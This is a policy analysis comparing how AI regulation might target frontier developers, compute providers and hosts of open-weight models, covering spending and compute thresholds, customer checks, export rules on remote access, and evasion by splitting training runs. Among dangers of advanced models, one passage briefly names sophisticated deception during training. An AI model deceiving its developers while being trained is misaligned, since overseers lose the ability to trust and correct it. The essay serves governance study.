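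The bank comparison is convincing, but it isn't specific to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system on which hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies depend, and note that an attack on it could do dramatic harm even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities. That description fits a large inference operator. They assume that, for the foreseeable future, the most widely used systems will mostly belong to frontier developers or firms acting for them. Where that is true, a rule for large developers also covers this dependence. E, which runs a model that A published and B altered, is an exception, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for continuous supervision applies equally to it.

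### A billion dollars a year

Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term means work to develop or train advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing abilities comparable to or better than a typical person's across many kinds of task. Spending on renting out chips, storing weights or answering queries would not count.

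Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the spending threshold as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computation, or combine a spending test with a FLOP test. It could also keep a FLOP trigger but apply the resulting duties to the whole firm, which they consider a sensible intermediate step. They recognise that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, but expect existing tests of common control to prevent this.

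They think spending thresholds will need revising less often than FLOP thresholds, and that legislators without technical training will find them easier to follow. The second claim is more persuasive, because dollar thresholds will probably need adjusting too, if not as often. A year after their paper, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, already had an upper tier for developers that spend at least $10 billion over three years.

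A high spending threshold leaves the government with very few firms to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and expect officials' time and expertise to be scarcer than money. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, listed government agencies' lack of AI expertise among the obstacles to strict rules and recommended starting with a register of large models, from which a regulator could grow. ARI wants permanent teams of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Although there are few developers now, it doubts that the government could keep examining them continuously as their number and the list of risks grew, and it would let accredited private firms do part of the work.

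Officials can also act quickly when only a few firms matter. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an earlier proposal from ARI, says that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI considers this a makeshift licensing scheme and wants proper rules in its place. Still, the government only had to deal with two companies, and neither had published its models' weights. It could not have restricted a model this way once people had downloaded the weights.

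Regulating only large developers also helps small firms, because much of the cost of compliance, such as hiring auditors and writing risk frameworks, does not shrink in proportion to the company. A $1 billion threshold spares start-ups entirely and so avoids concentrating the market further in the largest developers. Toner and Fist saw the same advantage in thresholds based on training compute, because the biggest models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But they warned that strict duties would tempt developers to manipulate their figures, just as some people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They also considered light duties on compute providers a possible complement to rules for developers.

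### The options in the California report

Governor Gavin Newsom requested a report after vetoing SB 1047, and a group of academics finished it three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of threshold that a law can use. They are based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make a model (such as training compute), the model's properties (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

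The paper's basic advice is to choose the threshold that fits the purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use revenue, one that fears misuse can use tests of dangerous capabilities, and one that fears large-scale disruption can use the number of users. A developer can estimate training compute before training, but can only test the model afterwards and count its users later still, when it is too late to impose duties about training data. Outsiders also need to be able to check the figure used. The paper mentions an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and warns that such rules may achieve very little.

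Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, showed that a small company can make a very influential model. A headcount threshold could also miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, yet cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids covering that kind of company because it counts only spending on advanced AI, but it would still miss a developer that, like DeepSeek, achieves a great deal with little money.

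The best example, o1-mini, has the same weakness. A rule for large developers would have covered it because OpenAI was already large, but would not cover an equally capable small model from a small firm. The spending trigger therefore improves on a FLOP threshold only for small models from large developers.

The academics would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. In principle they prefer tests of risk and measures of impact, but they recognise that evaluators have not agreed on which tests to trust and that the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. They propose that governments develop other ways of monitoring the market. In a footnote they suggest that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and for a second firm that modifies its model, but they do not say what the second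 firm's duties should be.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Nearly all the main American proposals of 2026 focus on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state and international legislation up to June, found that the same four measures for frontier developers kept recurring. Modest state bills that resembled what companies already did became law, while more ambitious ones failed. This is better evidence of what legislators could pass than of what would work.

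Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Compute providers, hosts and inference operators would have no duties of their own. A few firms might still be affected, because Anthropic wants security requirements for third parties that receive privileged access to a covered model, such as access to a version with reduced safeguards.

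OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "large frontier developers" but gives no figure to define them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for specifying the override of state law in much more detail than the thresholds on which the scheme depends. OpenAI's plan calls for the government to acquire computing power and protect it through export controls, but never treats computing power as a reason to regulate the companies that rent it out. One measure would affect inference operators indirectly by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying services that relied on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. Operators could lose federal contracts as a result, but could still serve other customers.

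Google proposes dividing regulation by type of system. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight to set standards for the most advanced models, and for existing laws, updated where necessary, to cover widely used applications. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, industry would fund this organisation, which would also oversee pre-release audits. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Walker (2026) liken it to FINRA, the body through which American securities brokers police their own industry. E's chatbot would seem to fall under the existing laws, for which Walker's examples are child safety, copyright and changes in employment. Walker's summary mentions neither compute providers nor hosts. That omission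 isn't necessarily wrong, but it suits Google, which is a large compute provider.

ARI limits its plan to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", those that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which addresses one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaints. Compute providers and hosts would have no duties. ARI expects more cases of significant fine-tuning to fall within the plan's scope as capabilities advance, but does not explain how a fine-tuning firm below the thresholds would qualify.

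Proposals in Congress are similar, with some useful variations. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies together. Under the bill, a developer may need to carry out a fresh risk assessment when it releases a model's weights or newly allows customers to fine-tune the model. The bill therefore covers hosting and fine-tuning through the developer that permits them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has no fixed FLOP threshold. It defines frontier models by their capabilities and includes systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In September OpenAI also called for mandatory "capability-based" national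 regulation.

### A developer behind the frontier

The money thresholds would miss Developer A if it spent a total of $200 million a year on AI research and earned little because it gives its model away. Yet its training run took about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $83 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour.

| Proposal | What brings a developer in | Developer A |
|---|---|---|
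| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Outside |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Outside, because of the money tests |
| OpenAI | Being a "large frontier developer" | Unclear; outside if Congress copies the state thresholds |
| Walker, for Google | Making the most advanced models | Unclear |
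| FRONTIER Act, main developer duties | Over 10^26 FLOP, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Outside |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Outside |

The EU, by contrast, would put its heaviest model duties on A. Whether the American approach is a mistake depends on what A's model can do, which can't be determined from the model's FLOP total or A's budget.

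Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would pose further dangers, such as sophisticated deception during training, or more dangerous help with weapons because the model could carry out more of the work itself. Governments would still need to find out what the newest systems could do, and they would look to the firms building them.

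They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms made the dangerous models, a second entity-based scheme might cover them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are most confident that society should spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. Anthropic takes much the same position. It expects AI-assisted hacking to spread well beyond the developers it would regulate, and devotes half of its framework to measures such as repairing software faster and screening DNA orders, which would help wherever an attacker got the model.

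The reply succeeds against anyone who would abolish rules on large developers because smaller ones may catch up, but it does not justify exempting smaller developers such as A. Large developers' reports could help. If they showed that models at a certain level could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials would have some warning before A reached that level and would know what to test for. But none of the proposals that exclude A would require A to run the test or delay uploading its model.

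Congress could lower the thresholds to include A, but it would lose some of the advantages of supervising only a handful of firms and would have to lower them again as training became more efficient. Anthropic and ARI both propose that an agency review the criteria regularly, and both expect a move towards thresholds based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its FLOP and money thresholds but not lower them, so a developer that matched today's most dangerous models with a tenth of the computation would not be covered until Congress passed another law.

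Even a threshold low enough to cover A would work mainly before release, because once the model is released, only the firms that store, adapt and run copies of it can interrupt its use.

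## The case for duties on compute providers

A compute provider can act before a developer has a model to release. The developer needs the provider's chips for the whole training run, so the provider can ask questions before the run starts and stop it at any point before it finishes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the law should use this position. They propose duties for firms that supply computing power at the scale the most advanced models need, in addition to the rules for developers.

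Rules for developers depend largely on what developers report about themselves. A developer must notify the European Commission once it expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. If it failed to notify the Commission, or reported a tenth of the true figure, the AI Office would have no record of its own to check, but the developer's compute provider would have one because it has to bill the developer.

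Governments already rely on airlines to verify passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and on banks to keep customer records and query suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues think compute providers are well suited to similar work. Few providers can supply enough chips for a frontier model, far fewer than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI companies.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

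Heim and colleagues describe four capacities: compute providers can be securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, F guards the building, updates its machines' firmware, keeps customers' jobs apart and defends the network. A is still responsible for the security of its own passwords, staff and code. Heim and colleagues expect that if both firms do this well, they will withstand most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggest higher security standards for any provider with the equipment to train a frontier model.

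Record keeping means that a compute provider holds information about who its customers are and how much computing they use. The provider would usually hand over these records only in response to a legal demand, though a law could require it to report the largest training runs automatically. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a model to the company that trained it, which matters most when that company has kept no proper records of its own.

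A verifier also checks what customers claim. Suppose A declares that it is training forty small models with 10^24 FLOP each. Together they would use as much compute as one large model, but forty groups of chips working separately produce different network traffic from 20,000 chips working together. F could notice the mismatch and ask A to explain it.

As an enforcer, compute provider F could refuse to start a large job until A proves that it has notified the government, or it could slow or stop a job that breaks the rules. F can already close any customer's account, but it can't pick out one model among several that a customer runs, at least without looking at the customer's code or data. If inference operator E rented F's machines and one of E's models proved dangerous, F might have to shut down E's entire service.

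### Estimating training compute from the bill

Heim and colleagues call the second part of verification "compute accounting". In its simplest form, this means calculating the total computation, F, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed the customer achieves, and the time the chips run.

Suppose A rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, twice as many as in the earlier version of the example and for about half as long. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. A achieves 40 percent of this on average, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

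20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2×10^6 ≈ 4×10^25 FLOP

F's billing records show the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' maximum speed. Only the 40 percent is a guess. The total would be 3.1×10^25 if the true figure were 30 percent and 5.2×10^25 if it were 50 percent. To stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25, A would have to run the chips at less than 10 percent of their maximum speed, which would waste most of an expensive rental.

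The bill is less useful for checking California's threshold. At full speed, the same 60 days would yield 1.04×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the 10^26 at which SB 53 begins to apply. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but F could not rule out a violation from the bill alone.

F can improve the estimate by reading the chips' counts of the instructions they carry out and by measuring memory use, traffic between machines and electricity consumption. Even the best measurement gives only an upper limit on the final model's training compute, because F may not know which operations contributed to that model. For example, the European Commission leaves failed experiments out of its count, but F cannot easily tell them from successful ones.

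A regulator would also have to settle the assumptions in advance, because different assumptions could change the estimate enough to decide whether a customer falls under a rule. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of maximum speed. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so by the formula above 60,000 of them would reach nearly 1.6×10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

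### Telling training from inference

A might have used the 20,000 chips to answer queries rather than to train a model. F therefore has to work out what kind of job the chips are running, a task that Heim and colleagues call workload classification.

A frontier training run is likely to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the internet. The machines communicate in regular patterns because the chips have to combine their corrections to the model after every batch of text. During inference, queries and answers usually pass in and out continuously, demand rises and falls with the users' day, and a small group of chips can serve people without waiting for the rest.

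Providers already hold much of this information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that they often collect such data to improve their services. A provider would first list the hardware that could efficiently train a frontier model. It would then gather examples of known jobs on that hardware and use them to set rules or train a classifier. Any customer who wanted the listed hardware would have to prove its identity and declare its planned use. The provider would compare the declaration with the observed pattern of use and look into unclear cases.

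The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used data from an MIT supercomputer to distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Others achieved similar results on high-performance computing jobs, in some cases using only electricity consumption data. However, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers' use is far more varied.

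An error rate of 5 percent could also be too high. Suppose F has 1,000 jobs large enough to examine, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier correctly labels 95 percent of each kind. It would find nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. If F reported every flagged job to the government, about five out of six reports would be false alarms. The scheme therefore needs the declarations and follow-up questions.

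Training has become harder to recognise since the paper appeared. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind the better ones. Producing those answers is inference, so part of a training run may look like serving users, although it would send little data to the outside world. Heim and colleagues expected the patterns to change with methods and hardware, and wanted providers to keep their classifiers up to date.

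A customer can also disguise a job, for example by using an inefficient method that produces an unusual pattern. At the rent of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, A's 60 days cost about $86 million, and a disguise that required 20 percent more computing would add $17 million. Some developers would pay that to avoid a delay of several months, so the penalties for evasion would have to be higher.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

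President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave compute providers a small part of the role that Heim and colleagues describe. It told companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. It also directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to identify and report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

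The threshold for clusters was rather high. A cluster would need 100,000 of F's chips to reach it, but 50,000 of them running at 40 percent of maximum speed could train a model using 10^26 FLOP in less than two months.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small, and find out who ultimately owned each one. Critics said such a broad duty would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and put American cloud firms at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues would cover only customers who use enough computing for a frontier model, but they would include domestic ones. Under the order, American developers reported their own training runs, and nobody was responsible for checking the reports.

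President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. The reports on foreign customers' training runs rested only on the revoked order.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further because it treated foreign and domestic customers alike. Section 22604 would have applied to operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down the customer's training or models. In Heim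 and colleagues' terms, the operator would have been a record keeper, a verifier and, potentially, an enforcer.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. He did not single out the clause on clusters, so the veto is weak evidence of whether that clause could have become law on its own.

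### The remote-access rules of 2026

The United States now makes some compute providers check their customers, but for a different purpose, which is to keep advanced computing power from China. American export rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, had not considered cloud computing an export. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud firms had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

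The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access similar to its power over shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it had not passed the Senate by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

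BIS has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

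"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If F's chips each perform 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, they score 16,000 each, so the limit is 750 chips. In a year at 40 percent of maximum speed, 750 chips would perform about 9.5×10^24 operations, just below the EU's training threshold. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the executive order or SB 1047 did.

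The rule also covers changes of use. If F's data centre is in Malaysia and F starts renting 1,000 of its existing chips to a Chinese company, F needs a licence even though the chips never move. F's supplier shares the responsibility. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and to treat missing information as a warning sign they must resolve before shipping. Data centres already serving the restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, unless they contain generative models.

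BIS's legal power to do this is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

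Congress may soon settle part of the question. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Accounts of its chip ban differ. Eastland describes a ban on sales to China for at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban that also covers remote access.

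| Measure | Consequence for F if it rents A 20,000 chips for 60 days | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identity check if F is American and A is foreign; no training report, because A stays below 10^26 FLOP | Not final when President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports |
| SB 1047, section 22604 | None, unless F's whole cluster has at least 100,000 such chips and A rents enough to train a covered model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
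| BIS rule on remote access | Licence needed if F's data centre is abroad and A or its ultimate parent is Chinese | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | None directly; BIS would get clearer powers | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Restrictions if A is Chinese | Due to go into the defence bill, not yet law |

The rules now in force depend on the customer's nationality. If an American developer rents a million chips, none of these measures requires the provider to ask what they are for, nor does the EU's AI Act. The BIS rule shows that a government can make foreign data-centre operators investigate their customers, including who owns them. Using the same checks for systemic risk would require a trigger based on the size or nature of the computing job.

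### Helping to enforce rules and posing a risk

In all these proposals, F helps enforce rules that are mainly about its customers. Facts about A, such as its nationality or the size of its training run, trigger F's duties. A law could also designate F because F is itself a source of risk. If E's chatbot and hundreds of other services run on F's machines, one software error or cyberattack could interrupt them all. Society's dependence on F would then trigger the duties, which would concern matters such as backup capacity. European financial law already designates some cloud firms that banks depend on.

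These two reasons for regulation apply to different firms. A little-known company that rents all its chips to one developer may be a very useful source of information about training, although its failure would affect hardly anyone else. A cloud firm that serves hospitals and payroll offices may never host a frontier training run, but its failure would cause serious disruption. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers neither firm directly, because it ties the risk to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

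Heim and colleagues mostly want compute providers to help check other firms, though their argument for better security also mentions that attacks on AI services could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. They say governments could license compute providers, as they do operators of other critical infrastructure, mainly because a firm must be trustworthy before it can check others. For example, Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

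Enforcement duties could also make dependence on F more dangerous. If F misclassified a job and wrongly suspended E's account, E's 20 million users would lose their service. A duty to stop jobs would therefore need clear rules about who decides and how quickly a customer can appeal. These rules would be especially important for inference, because the public would barely notice a two-day pause in a training run, even though it would cost money.

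### Customer confidentiality

Many customers would not want their compute provider to investigate them for the government. A customer's code, training data and weights are valuable secrets. Competitors could use even the size and timing of its training run to estimate when to expect its next model.

Heim and colleagues reply that F can estimate FLOP and classify jobs without reading customers' code or data. It needs only the billing and maintenance data described above, most of which it already holds. They would check only the few customers who use enough computing for a frontier model. Nearly all of these are companies, and European data protection law mainly protects information about individuals, so it would seldom prevent the checks. F could also keep the records confidential and alert the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues acknowledge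 that some detailed measurements could reveal something about a customer's data, and they want contracts to state clearly what the provider collects and why.

Because of this limited access, F also cannot confirm that A ran a particular safety test or left biological data out of the training text. Confidential computing might eventually make such checks possible. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area whose contents are hidden from the machine's owner. The chip can certify one fact, such as which test a customer ran, without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully tested this for regulating large training jobs.

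Heim and colleagues respond less convincingly to the concern that customers may distrust governments. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. In 2022, the American government used a surveillance law to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European developer might reasonably worry that records collected for AI safety would end up with an intelligence agency. As a partial solution, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report on customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments.

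### Jobs split between several providers

A developer could try to keep the training compute that each provider records below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For example, it could rent 20,000 chips from each of five providers in turn, for 12 days each, and copy the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would calculate about 8×10^24 FLOP, although the total would be 4×10^25.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. At A's rate, 20,000 chips pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so a 12-day rental on that scale should already attract attention. They also propose that providers exchange information in a form that protects customers' secrets. Sharing customer data between competitors may raise problems under competition law, but reporting to a regulator that adds up the figures would avoid much of this difficulty.

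They also argue that splitting a job among providers is impractical if the threshold is slightly above the computing used for current models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips, without anyone noticing. This argument works well for developers who aim far above the threshold, but A exceeds the EU's threshold by a factor of only four, so five providers would be enough.

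### Decentralised training

Splitting a training job into shorter ones run one after another still leaves 20,000 chips in one place. Decentralised training spreads a run across several sites at once, which could make each part look unremarkable.

Large training runs have traditionally needed one site, or several with extremely fast connections, because the chips must share their corrections after every batch. A's model has 400 billion parameters. If each correction takes up two bytes, one correction per parameter comes to about 800 gigabytes. If each batch contains 16 million tokens, A finishes a batch about every five seconds. Two sites keeping identical copies of the model would therefore have to exchange about 800 gigabytes every five seconds, far more than an ordinary commercial connection can carry.

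Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. If the sites combined them after every 500 batches, they would have about 42 minutes between exchanges. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer 800 gigabytes in 11 minutes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and a model as large as A's is less certain to learn equally well this way. But the connection between the sites would no longer be the main obstacle.

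Suppose A rents 2,000 chips from each of ten providers for 60 days. Each provider would record about 4×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and the rate would no longer reveal A. But A would still be a large customer, paying each provider more than $8 million at the assumed rent. A duty to check identities could start well below the threshold for systemic risk, so that the providers' records would at least show the same company behind all ten jobs. If A were Chinese, the BIS rule's limit of about 750 chips would apply to each job separately. The rule also combines "linked data centres" that share their work through a network, so it is harder to escape by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites.

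Training on thousands of privately owned computers would be harder to oversee because no compute provider would be involved. A developer would need many more than 20,000 of them, since they are slower and their owners often switch them off. This is not yet a realistic way to train the most advanced models, but it may become realistic for models somewhat behind them. Heim and colleagues accept that such technical changes could weaken regulation through compute providers and recommend developing other methods alongside it.

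### Data centres abroad

If only one country made compute providers check their customers, developers could use data centres somewhere else. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese companies shows that developers do this when the stakes are high enough. Heim and colleagues expect strict national rules to drive away ordinary customers too, which would leave the regulating country with less to observe.

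One possible answer is a "club" in which the United States and its allies, which control much of the production of advanced chips, would sell them only to countries that supervise their compute providers. An international body could coordinate the rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. However, the restrictions could damage the American chip industry and would stop working once other countries could make equally good chips.

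Since the paper appeared, the United States has developed similar rules for its own purposes. Its November rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, including those inside foreign-made machines. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some advanced chips to go to China if, among other conditions, the buyer runs "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has added its own condition and will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

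These measures make the offshore objection less convincing than it was in 2024. The operator of a Malaysian data centre that depends on American chips cannot easily ignore American rules. But the United States is using its influence to deny computing power to rivals, and allied governments might be less willing to cooperate if the United States demanded reports on their own developers. Heim and colleagues note that India, Japan and the United Kingdom all want their own computing capacity. The EU would also struggle to act alone, because the leading AI chips come from American companies.

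### Developers that own their chips

Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed. When the developer is also the compute provider, no independent company bills for the compute or can refuse a job. Several of the most important developers provide their own compute or have close financial ties to their provider.

Heim and colleagues would not let companies avoid the duties by treating their computing as internal. But they recognise that a company has little reason to report itself and close business partners may cover for each other. They therefore suggest whistleblower protection, inspections by the regulator and rules, backed by competition law if necessary, to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Inspectors could look at the same electricity, network and chip data that an independent provider would use. This would work, but the government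 would have to do more of the checking, whereas the main attraction of using compute providers was that they would do much of it.

Chip sellers could supply some of the missing information. Heim and colleagues discuss a register of advanced chip sales and transfers, which the government could use to identify who owns enough chips to train a frontier model. The Chip Security Act, which is also due to go into the American defence bill, would require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland, Nvidia has now announced that specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States must install software that can locate its chips for government audits. Location data could confirm that 20,000 chips are where their owner claims, but an inspector would need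 other data to determine whether they are training a model.

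## The case for duties on hosts of open-weight models

A compute provider loses its leverage over a developer once the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere. To let the public download the model, the developer still has to publish the weights somewhere, and many developers choose one of a few large repositories. The repository's host can therefore intervene after training ends and before anyone downloads the model. The host keeps some influence afterwards because later users will probably look for the model there.

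Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, compare model repositories with social media platforms, which also store and display what users upload. They expect governments to put similar pressure on the repositories. But a model is harder to judge than a photograph, because it may contain unlawful material and can also produce new material.

### What a host controls

A host decides who may open an account and what an uploader must supply, such as a verified name, a description of the model or test results. Hosts have usually asked for very little. A host also decides how easily people can find and use a model. It can leave the model out of search results and lists of popular models, require visitors to log in, or switch off the model's in-browser demo.

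Hugging Face lets uploaders gate a model, so that visitors must accept the licence and give their contact details before downloading it. For LLaMA 2, Meta went further and gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. An ordinary gate gives the uploader a record of who downloaded the model, but hosts did not verify the details when Gorwa and Veale were writing. The two suggest that such gates may be little more than "friction theatre".

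Hugging Face considered or used several of these controls in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a hateful discussion board on 4chan and uploaded the result as GPT-4chan. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff then looked for a licence or gate that would limit the model to research, found none, and blocked all access. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case at the time.

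### Published rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face wrote more detailed rules afterwards, and other large hosts have their own. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared platforms' rules, including those of the Chinese platform ModelScope. They also searched eight platforms for image generators advertised for uses that such rules prohibit or restrict.

| Host | Rules that matter for models | Enforcement |
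|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The 2023 policy bans sexual content involving minors or made without consent, malicious code, and content that promotes weapons development | Blocked GPT-4chan in 2022 and removed singing models of Xi Jinping in 2023 |
| ModelScope | Prohibits or restricts sexual content, imitations of real people, hate, political misinformation and infringement of intellectual property | Wang and colleagues found 20 of the harmful image generators there |
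| GitHub | Does not tolerate content associated with sexual exploitation; restricts malware when GitHub's own servers deliver it in an active attack | Removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undresses women in photographs, in 2019; others were online in 2023 |
| Civitai | Banned sexual depictions of real people in 2023 and all models of real people in 2025 | Removed the real-person models under pressure from payment companies |

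The researchers found 20 harmful models on ModelScope, 621 on Hugging Face and 10,678 on Civitai. This doesn't show that ModelScope is stricter, because they searched by keyword and the platforms attract different kinds of uploaders.

Hosts already automate some checks. A partner company scans uploads to Hugging Face for malicious code, and visitors can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Under the platform's current rules, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk before publishing anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

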